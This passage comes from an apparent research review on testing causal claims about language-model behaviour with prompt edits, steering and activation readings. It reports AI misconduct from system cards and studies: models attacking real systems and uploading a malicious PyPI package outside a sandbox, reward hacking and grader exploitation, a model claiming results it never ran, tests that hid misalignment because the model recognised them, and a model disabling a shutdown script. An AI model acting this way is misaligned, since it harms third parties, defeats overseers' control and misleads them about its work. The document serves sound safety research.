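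CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigator model flags unexpected behaviour in them. An investigator agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments per case. Each experiment edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs. In one case, Gemma made a coding error, and the proposed explanation was that misleading parameter names in a function had caused it. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

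The researchers used the measured outcomes to evaluate interpretability tools. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and estimated the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also make five calls to a tool that read the target model's activations. The tools were a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a language model trained to explain activations), and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which includes a verbalizer like the one for Mythos Preview.

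No tool improved on reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models, three families of predictor and many variations in how the predictor used the tools. In the Gemma case, an NLA reading helped the predictor recognise the influence of the parameter names, but other readings left out the relevant information or misled the predictor. Most described the prompt feature and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but not whether one caused the other.

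Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, give several reasons why their findings may not carry over to system cards. Most behaviours in their data were simple, such as coding mistakes, and more sophisticated ones, such as fooling a grader, may have clearer internal representations. System cards often describe what a model believed, which can be useful even without a causal claim. They also tend to discuss unusually specific or surprising readings, which may be more informative than average ones.

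The researchers have some criticism of system cards. The statement that a model regarded its workaround as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have used the workaround without that belief, and this is a counterfactual claim. They advise treating causal claims based on tool outputs as "suggestive evidence" and testing them by changing the prompt or the activations where possible. They also recommend separating what a transcript already shows from what only the tool reveals.

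CHIVE tests causes in the prompt. An edit that removes a behaviour shows that the edited text mattered, but not which activation carried its effect. The null result therefore doesn't rule out that an activation triggers an output. It also doesn't apply to steering, because the tools could only read activations. The labels are also noisy. With 30 responses per condition, the difference between two rates near 50% has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

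### Editing the transcripts of real incidents

Prompt edits can also test explanations of serious misbehaviour. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July the company said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements.

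Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation while uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. If that belief explained its actions, evidence that the internet was real should have made it more cautious. Anthropic edited the transcript at two points to add such evidence and sampled new continuations. Adding the evidence just before the model committed to the upload raised the share of continuations that acknowledged the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share that acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%.

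This refutes the claim that doubts about the simulation were enough to stop the model. It doesn't show that the belief was irrelevant, because a model that writes that a target "may" be real might still treat a simulation as more likely. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated alternative.

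That line may also have worked as a warning. In a separate test, a reminder of the task's limits stopped the model in 90% of continuations when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Testing an equally prominent warning that did not indicate whether the host was real would help separate the effect of the belief from the effect of a recent interruption.

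A single transcript can be misleading about what triggered a decision. In one incident, an internal research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When Anthropic resampled from that point, the model stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of continuations. With a fictitious company name, it never stopped. Recognition therefore seems to have made stopping possible without making it likely.

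Anthropic also wrote the beginning of the model's private reasoning. The model stopped in every continuation when this text described the situation as real, and in none when it described the internet as simulated. It stopped in 14% of continuations when the text was neutral, so adding text may have had a small effect, but far too small to explain the difference between the other two results.

With Claude Opus 4.7, the edits separated the belief that the target was real from the belief that the attack was allowed. The model's output already described the target as a real company, but it also described the attack as allowed by the exercise. Adding a registration record that made the company look more real barely changed the rate of action against it, from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was forbidden lowered the rate to 23%, and a stronger note from the user lowered it to zero. These results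 suggest that the model's actions depended much more on whether the attack seemed authorised than on whether the company seemed real.

All these experiments start from transcripts in which the model had already misbehaved, and Anthropic warns that the continuations may partly carry on that behaviour. Anthropic trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to questions more than it trusts resampling. That ranking seems wrong for a causal claim, because only resampling changes the supposed cause. The models' reasoning and answers can help researchers choose which edit to try.

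The evidence from activations was much weaker. NLA readings contained signs that the internet was real at 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated. The evidence available to the model did come from the real internet, so its activations may have reflected that evidence without the model concluding that the internet was real. Anthropic considers the readings inconclusive by themselves.

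### Later system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 contains a more complete causal analysis. NLA readings and probes suggested that a version of the model often represented a grader while writing code during training. Anthropic then steered against this representation on a random sample of the training environments most open to grader exploitation. The model became less likely to label minor decisions as judgment calls or to announce that it was following instructions. As a control, the experiment included a vector made from two sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station.

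The researchers also edited training prompts to resemble ordinary use. This made the same habits less common but only modestly reduced the NLA readings of grader awareness. Anthropic concludes from the two interventions together that grader awareness is only one of several influences on the habits.

In other cases in the same card, Anthropic still concludes more than its evidence supports. It cautions that NLA readings don't establish that a model is acting on the concepts they mention. But in one case, the model abandoned a search with 2.43 million tokens left, and the readings mentioned an exhausted budget. Anthropic wrote that this suggests a mistaken association partly drove the early stop, but it reports no intervention on that transcript. Changing the displayed token count or steering against the association would have tested the explanation.

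One episode comes close to the joint analysis that Peiris requested. A probe for "feeling bored" flagged a transcript of a reward hack, in which the model copied a reference solution from the project's history. NLA readings described reasoning about how to make this look like good engineering. But the emotion was boredom, and the pipeline had selected the transcript for its high probe score, so the case doesn't favor either of her hypotheses.

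Anthropic also compared probes, NLA readings and follow-up questions as measures of whether the model recognises an evaluation. The three measures correlated only weakly across test transcripts. A claim that evaluation awareness triggers good behaviour could therefore hold for one measure and fail for another, so anyone making it should name the measure.

By September, the focus had moved back to reading activations. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a Claude-based investigator used an NLA on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, looking for differences between the model's internal representations and its output. The card reports no steering for this analysis, and all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model.

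In one example, the model claimed that one of its two game strategies had won "in my runs". The NLA readings described the results as invented. The session had no tools for running code, so a careful reader could have reached the same conclusion from the transcript.

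## Standards proposed for falsifiable causal claims

Anthropic's system cards base some causal statements on steering and others on readings alone. Researchers have proposed several standards for how much evidence such statements need. Morcos and Leavitt published an early one in 2020, and four more followed in 2026. One of the four, proposed in *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), applies to claims about how models explain their own answers.

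| Standard | What authors must provide | Example it would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Morcos and Leavitt | A specific hypothesis, a measurable prediction and a baseline | A striking picture of what one neuron responds to, offered as an account of the network |
| Joshi and colleagues | The exact quantity measured, the kind of evidence the claim needs, and the explanations still open | "This is *the* refusal circuit", on the basis of patching alone |
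| Lin and Liu | The assumptions that link the result to the causal claim, and what follows if they fail | A high faithfulness score presented as proof of a mechanism |
| Lee and colleagues | A stable unit, its predicted effects and a criterion for failure | A "refusal" feature found in chats that doesn't carry over to web text |
| Eftekharizadeh | A control that resembles the intervention but carries no information about the variable | A direction whose effect mostly remains after someone shuffles the labels used to fit it |

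### Baselines and thresholds

Morcos and Leavitt draw one of their warnings from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. In 2018, other researchers gave networks random weights and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps, many of which resembled the output of a simple edge detector. Edges stand out to people too, so a map could look sensible while revealing little about the network.

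Their strongest example hypothesis predicts that removing more selective neurons will do more damage, but it sets no minimum amount of damage for the hypothesis to pass. *Criterion C1 — Falsifiability*, a page on a website about standards for interpretability, requires researchers to set such a threshold before collecting data. Its example is the claim that one MLP in GPT-2 small is a main site for subject-verb agreement. The claim fails unless interchange interventions on 200 held-out prompts beat a random baseline by at least 0.10 in two of three runs. The page also rejects defining a circuit as whatever components pass the test, because researchers could then respond to every failure by adding a component.

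Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* requires researchers to register a prediction before generating the test data, test it on models they haven't examined, and then check that the claim holds outside the original distribution.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to check that their method reaches the same rung of Pearl's ladder of causation as their claim, and to list the explanations their tests can't tell apart. They compare the problem to telling a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one. The two look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a probe can't distinguish an activation that triggers refusals from one that merely accompanies them.

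Claude Opus 4.5, with human oversight, annotated 186 claims from 50 papers to measure how often their wording goes beyond the evidence. Of the 185 claims it could score, 99 (53.5%) allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. The gap was one rung for 76 of them, typically because a paper described a patching result as "the circuit". It was two rungs for the other 23, as when a paper reported a probing result as "the model encodes X".

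These figures depend heavily on the annotator. When seven language models applied the same instructions to the same claims, the share they judged to have a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. The instructions also made no allowance for hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". The study acknowledges that it therefore measures how a hurried reader might interpret a sentence, not what researchers meant.

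The proposal also treats "encodes" inconsistently, as a counterfactual claim in the annotation rules but as a claim of association in the checklist for authors. An author could follow the checklist, write "X encodes Y" after a probing experiment, and still have annotators record a two-rung gap between the claim and the evidence.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu take their standard from economics, where researchers are expected to state the assumptions behind a causal claim. They distinguish validation from identification. A patch that restores 80% of an output validates the claim that the patch has an effect. To identify the patched component as the route the model normally uses, a researcher must also assume that the patch didn't activate a dormant component.

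One audit examined ten papers, chosen to cover circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. Six discussed some identification assumptions, but none had a section on them. Three examined how sensitive their results were, but none included a test that could have refuted an assumption. Five used a validation score as causal support without distinguishing the two, three distinguished them partly, and the other two, both critiques of existing methods, kept them separate.

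A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no dedicated sections. This result was almost guaranteed because its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, which don't contain such sections. The coders found that 19 or 26 of the papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. The ten-paper audit is better evidence about disclosure because it covered the main text, but it had one coder and a hand-picked sample.

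Lin and Liu want a numbered list of assumptions, each with a test, a sensitivity analysis or a statement of what would count against it. They accept that such lists could become boilerplate. Requiring disclosure would also rule out few claims by itself, since an author can comply by listing an implausible assumption and admitting that nobody has tested it.

### Predictions about new cases

Lee and colleagues consider how to choose between two interpretations that fit all the existing data. In their translation model example, the neuron may respond either to doctors or to men. A sentence about a female doctor would distinguish the two interpretations because they predict different activations for it. Repeating the experiment on similar data would not distinguish them.

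Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and no family clearly meets all three criteria. These ratings are too coarse to be very useful, because whether a claim is falsifiable depends on its wording as well as on the method. Lamsiyah and colleagues more sensibly assess each claim separately. Lee and colleagues also rate probing as reproducible, although they want interpretations to hold on new distributions, and Joshi and colleagues cite probes that fail to do so.

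### A control for each variable

Eftekharizadeh asks whether a model uses the real cause of an answer when it later explains that answer. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions included a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the explanations mentioned the cue in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases. A model might still use the cue when computing an explanation that doesn't mention it, so Eftekharizadeh looked for the cue's influence in the activations.

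One experiment copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation, which moved the output measure by 0.194. Activations from a run whose cue named a different wrong option moved it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of which option the cue named.

In another experiment, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that track which option the cue named. In Llama-3.2-3B, these accounted for about 95% of the variation between paired activations on held-out questions. Erasing them shifted the next-token probabilities 0.28% as much as changing the cue would. This effect was small but reliably larger than that of random directions matched to the activations' usual variation, so a researcher using only that control would have accepted the result. But directions fitted the same way to shuffled cue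 labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

To pass, an effect must differ from zero, and the control must reproduce less than half of it, even at the upper end of a 95% interval. The control's effect must also stay within 10% of the effect of changing the cue. This last condition rules out almost nothing, because 10% is about 36 times the largest cue effect in the three main models.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed when Eftekharizadeh replaced the activation's value along the direction with its value under the other cue. This edit had only 0.05% of the effect of changing the cue, and it was about three times as large as the shuffled control's edit. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass but doesn't consider it clean evidence that the explanation uses the cue. The rule has no minimum effect size, but a claim about what triggers an output should have to meet one.

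### Where the standards disagree

The standards differ on what a failed test means. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* treats a claim as failed if the result misses the threshold, while Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the claim is "not established". Which conclusion is right depends on how specific the claim is. A cue might influence an explanation through a direction that nobody tested, so one null result can't show that the cue has no influence. But if a claim names the direction, the layer and a minimum effect, and the intervention works as intended, a smaller effect refutes it.

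Morcos and Leavitt disagree with Joshi and colleagues about what ablation can show. Morcos and Leavitt use it to test whether selective neurons are necessary for accuracy, meaning that average accuracy falls without them. Joshi and colleagues treat "necessary" as a counterfactual claim about what would have happened on a particular input. Their annotation rules class ablation as interventional evidence, so calling the neurons necessary on that basis would count as an overstatement. A paper can avoid the dispute by reporting the measured effect, such as "ablation lowered accuracy by eight points."

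The indirect-object circuit passes one standard and fails another. *Case Study*, from the same website as *Criterion C1*, gives it an "implicit pass" on falsifiability because it makes testable predictions, for example that name movers copy names. That pass is generous, since the website's own rule requires an explicit threshold set in advance. Lin and Liu found no falsifiability test in the original paper, but they were looking for tests of the assumptions behind patching.

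### A test plan for "desperation triggers reward hacking"

The following example plan and its numbers are invented. In it, "triggers" is a claim about mediation, and a second test checks whether raising the activation makes hacking more likely.

| Decision | Choice made before the test |
|---|---|
| Model | One saved version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, with fixed instructions and sampling settings |
| Tasks | 120 new pairs of coding tasks that differ only in the time limit, which an honest program can meet in one version but not the other |
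| Starting point | The same transcript for both versions, ending after three attempts that were too slow for either limit |
| Output | A next program that passes the supplied tests but fails hidden tests on fresh inputs |
| Direction and layer | The story-based "desperate" direction, about two-thirds of the way through the model |
| Strength range | The 5th to 95th percentile of readings in unsteered runs on separate development tasks |
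| Window | From the end of the third test result to the first token of the next program |
| Exclusions | Only runs that stop because of a technical fault |

The exclusion rule is strict because the intervention can affect everything the model writes afterwards. For example, if the intervention made the model give up more often, dropping the runs in which it gave up would bias the comparison.

In the main test, the researcher gives the model the impossible version of the task and holds the strength of the "desperate" activation at its average on the solvable version. If the claim is true and the model normally hacks in 30% of runs, that rate should fall by at least 10 percentage points. In the second test, the researcher gives the model the solvable version and raises the activation's strength to its average on the impossible version. If the claim is true, the hacking rate should rise by at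 least 5 percentage points.

With 20 runs per task, each condition has 2,400 runs. If the true effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval for the main effect is about 4 points on either side of the estimate. An observed fall of 15 points would support the claim, a fall of 4 would refute it, and a fall of 9 would leave it undecided.

Peiris's rival account is that the model represents having few options left, and the "desperate" direction merely correlates with that representation. To test this, the researcher builds a "few options" direction from unemotional texts, such as descriptions of chess positions with one legal move. The researcher then suppresses this direction and, separately, the part of "desperate" that doesn't overlap with it. If Peiris is right, the first intervention will reduce hacking and the second won't.

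Two further controls use random directions and a direction built from the same stories with shuffled emotion labels. All edits have the same average size, and each control must produce less than half of the main effect. The test can't be scored if the intervention raises the share of programs that don't run by more than 5 percentage points.

| Result | What the researcher may still claim |
|---|---|
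| Both predictions succeed, the controls have little effect, and the part of "desperate" outside "few options" still works | The "desperate" strength carries at least 10 points of the hacking on tasks of this kind |
| Hacking falls enough, but only the part shared with "few options" matters | A representation of limited options carries the effect, and the label "desperate" is wrong |
| Raising the strength increases hacking, but holding it down makes no difference | Adding the direction can cause hacking, but it doesn't explain ordinary hacking on these tasks |
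| A control reproduces at least half of the fall | Edits of this size reduce hacking, but the effect isn't specific to "desperate" |
| The whole interval for the fall lies below 10 points | The original claim has failed, though a smaller effect may exist |
| The interval includes 10 points, or too many programs don't run | Nothing yet |

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend weakening a claim in the third case even if the label and the steering result both look right. The best result would still cover only one model and time-limited coding tasks. It wouldn't show that desperation triggers blackmail, or that the same direction matters after ten failures.

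The last row matters because researchers may be tempted to count an unscoreable test as a success or a failure. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's pretraining, reports unscoreable tests separately. Of eight predictions about rescuing a rule, three passed, three failed and two were unscoreable. Of five predictions about eliminating a rule, three passed and two were unscoreable. Combining the two groups would have hidden that all the failures concerned rescue.

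### Would strict tests stifle exploration?

Researchers often find an interesting activation before they have a hypothesis about it, and a plan like this could discourage them from looking. It also requires many runs, 19,200 across its eight conditions. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes a broader point about planning research around expected benefits, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world.

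The standards let researchers explore freely and restrict only what they may conclude. Morcos and Leavitt call intuition an indispensable first step. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) distinguishes existing observations, which can suggest a hypothesis, from new ones, which can test it. A researcher can try every direction and layer on the development tasks without affecting the final test.

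Eftekharizadeh's fourth model shows why the final test needs new data. Erasing the cue direction had an estimated effect of 0.18% on the questions used to settle the design, and the interval excluded zero. On the test questions, the estimate was −0.06% and the interval included zero.

Strict thresholds can also lead to discoveries. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* credits them with three of its most useful results, because they made failures impossible to explain away. One result was that, late in training, a fast approximation to patching gave scores that ran opposite to the measured effects.

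### Systems with many interacting causes

Another objection is that no single activation will always cause an output in a system with so many interacting parts. Whether a model hacks may depend on the deadline, the number of failures and whether it has noticed a shortcut. This is a good reason to stop claiming that an activation is always necessary or sufficient for an output, but a claim about rates can still be falsified.

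Interactions can still make an average effect misleading. If researchers suspect that raising the "desperate" strength increases hacking only when a shortcut is visible, they should state that condition in the claim and test the model on tasks with and without a visible shortcut.

*The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* argues the opposite, that the field should aim for universal claims over limited domains. One such claim is that a pathway cannot bypass a safeguard unless a specific internal condition holds. Sampling can't establish this, so the essay calls for formal methods. A guarantee of this kind would be worth more than an estimated rate. But the proofs by Gross and colleagues covered only very small models, so for large models an estimated rate with a stated scope is more realistic.

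### Judging methods by their usefulness

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind take a different approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). They gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks, partly because self-repair makes causal interventions hard to interpret. They now judge a method by how well it performs on proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for a larger safety goal.

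The main example given for the pragmatic view is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misalignment on existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this direction, which came from a single pair of prompts. The researchers understood little of the mechanism, but on the pragmatic view they didn't need to understand it.

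But interpreting the 8% requires a causal claim. If steering only removed the model's awareness of the test, the figure reflects misbehaviour the tests had missed. If the added vector disrupted the model in some other way, it may have caused some of that misbehaviour. Google DeepMind recognises that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty, and the controls in the test plan address it.

The team's study of shutdown resistance has a similar gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied, and they concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. That is plausible, but a model with a real tendency to resist shutdown might also obey a firmer order, so the result does not fully separate the two explanations.

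Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which supports the pragmatic approach, also warns that the more researchers optimise for a proxy, the further it may drift from the goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so misses strategic deception.

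The two approaches overlap more than this dispute suggests, because Google DeepMind accepts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task. A monitor with a good record on new sessions is enough for flagging risky sessions, whatever causes the behaviour. A developer who wants to prevent hacking by suppressing "desperate" needs the intervention to work, but doesn't need to know why the model normally hacks. Claiming that the model hacks because of desperation requires the stricter test.

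### Narrowing a claim after a counterexample

*The Five Validity Types* describes some claims as validated but overclaimed, and recommends narrowing them to match the evidence. If a paper tested only coding tasks but wrote about misbehaviour in general, limiting the claim to coding is a correction, because the broader claim lacked support even though no result contradicted it.

A counterexample means the original claim has failed, and researchers should report that. A narrower claim is often still worth proposing, because the failure may reveal a real condition that the effect depends on. Suppose that suppressing the "desperate" activation doesn't reduce hacking enough across all 120 tasks but works well on the 12 that involve sorting. The new claim might be that the effect occurs only in sorting tasks.

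An effect found only on sorting tasks could easily be due to chance. If the tasks fall into ten independent groups and the intervention does nothing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one group will show a significant effect at the 5% level. The researcher therefore needs to repeat the intervention on new sorting tasks, where the effect should reappear, and on new tasks of other kinds, where it should stay small. If the effect is equally large on both, the claim that it is limited to sorting is wrong.

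A researcher must also be able to check whether a run falls within the claim's boundary before seeing the output. This is possible if the claim is limited to "sorting tasks", but not if it is limited to "cases of genuine desperation" and the only sign that desperation was genuine is that the model went on to hack. Every run with a high reading and no hacking would then fall outside the claim. Adding a new exception after each failure has the same effect more slowly, until the claim covers only the runs that the researcher has already seen.
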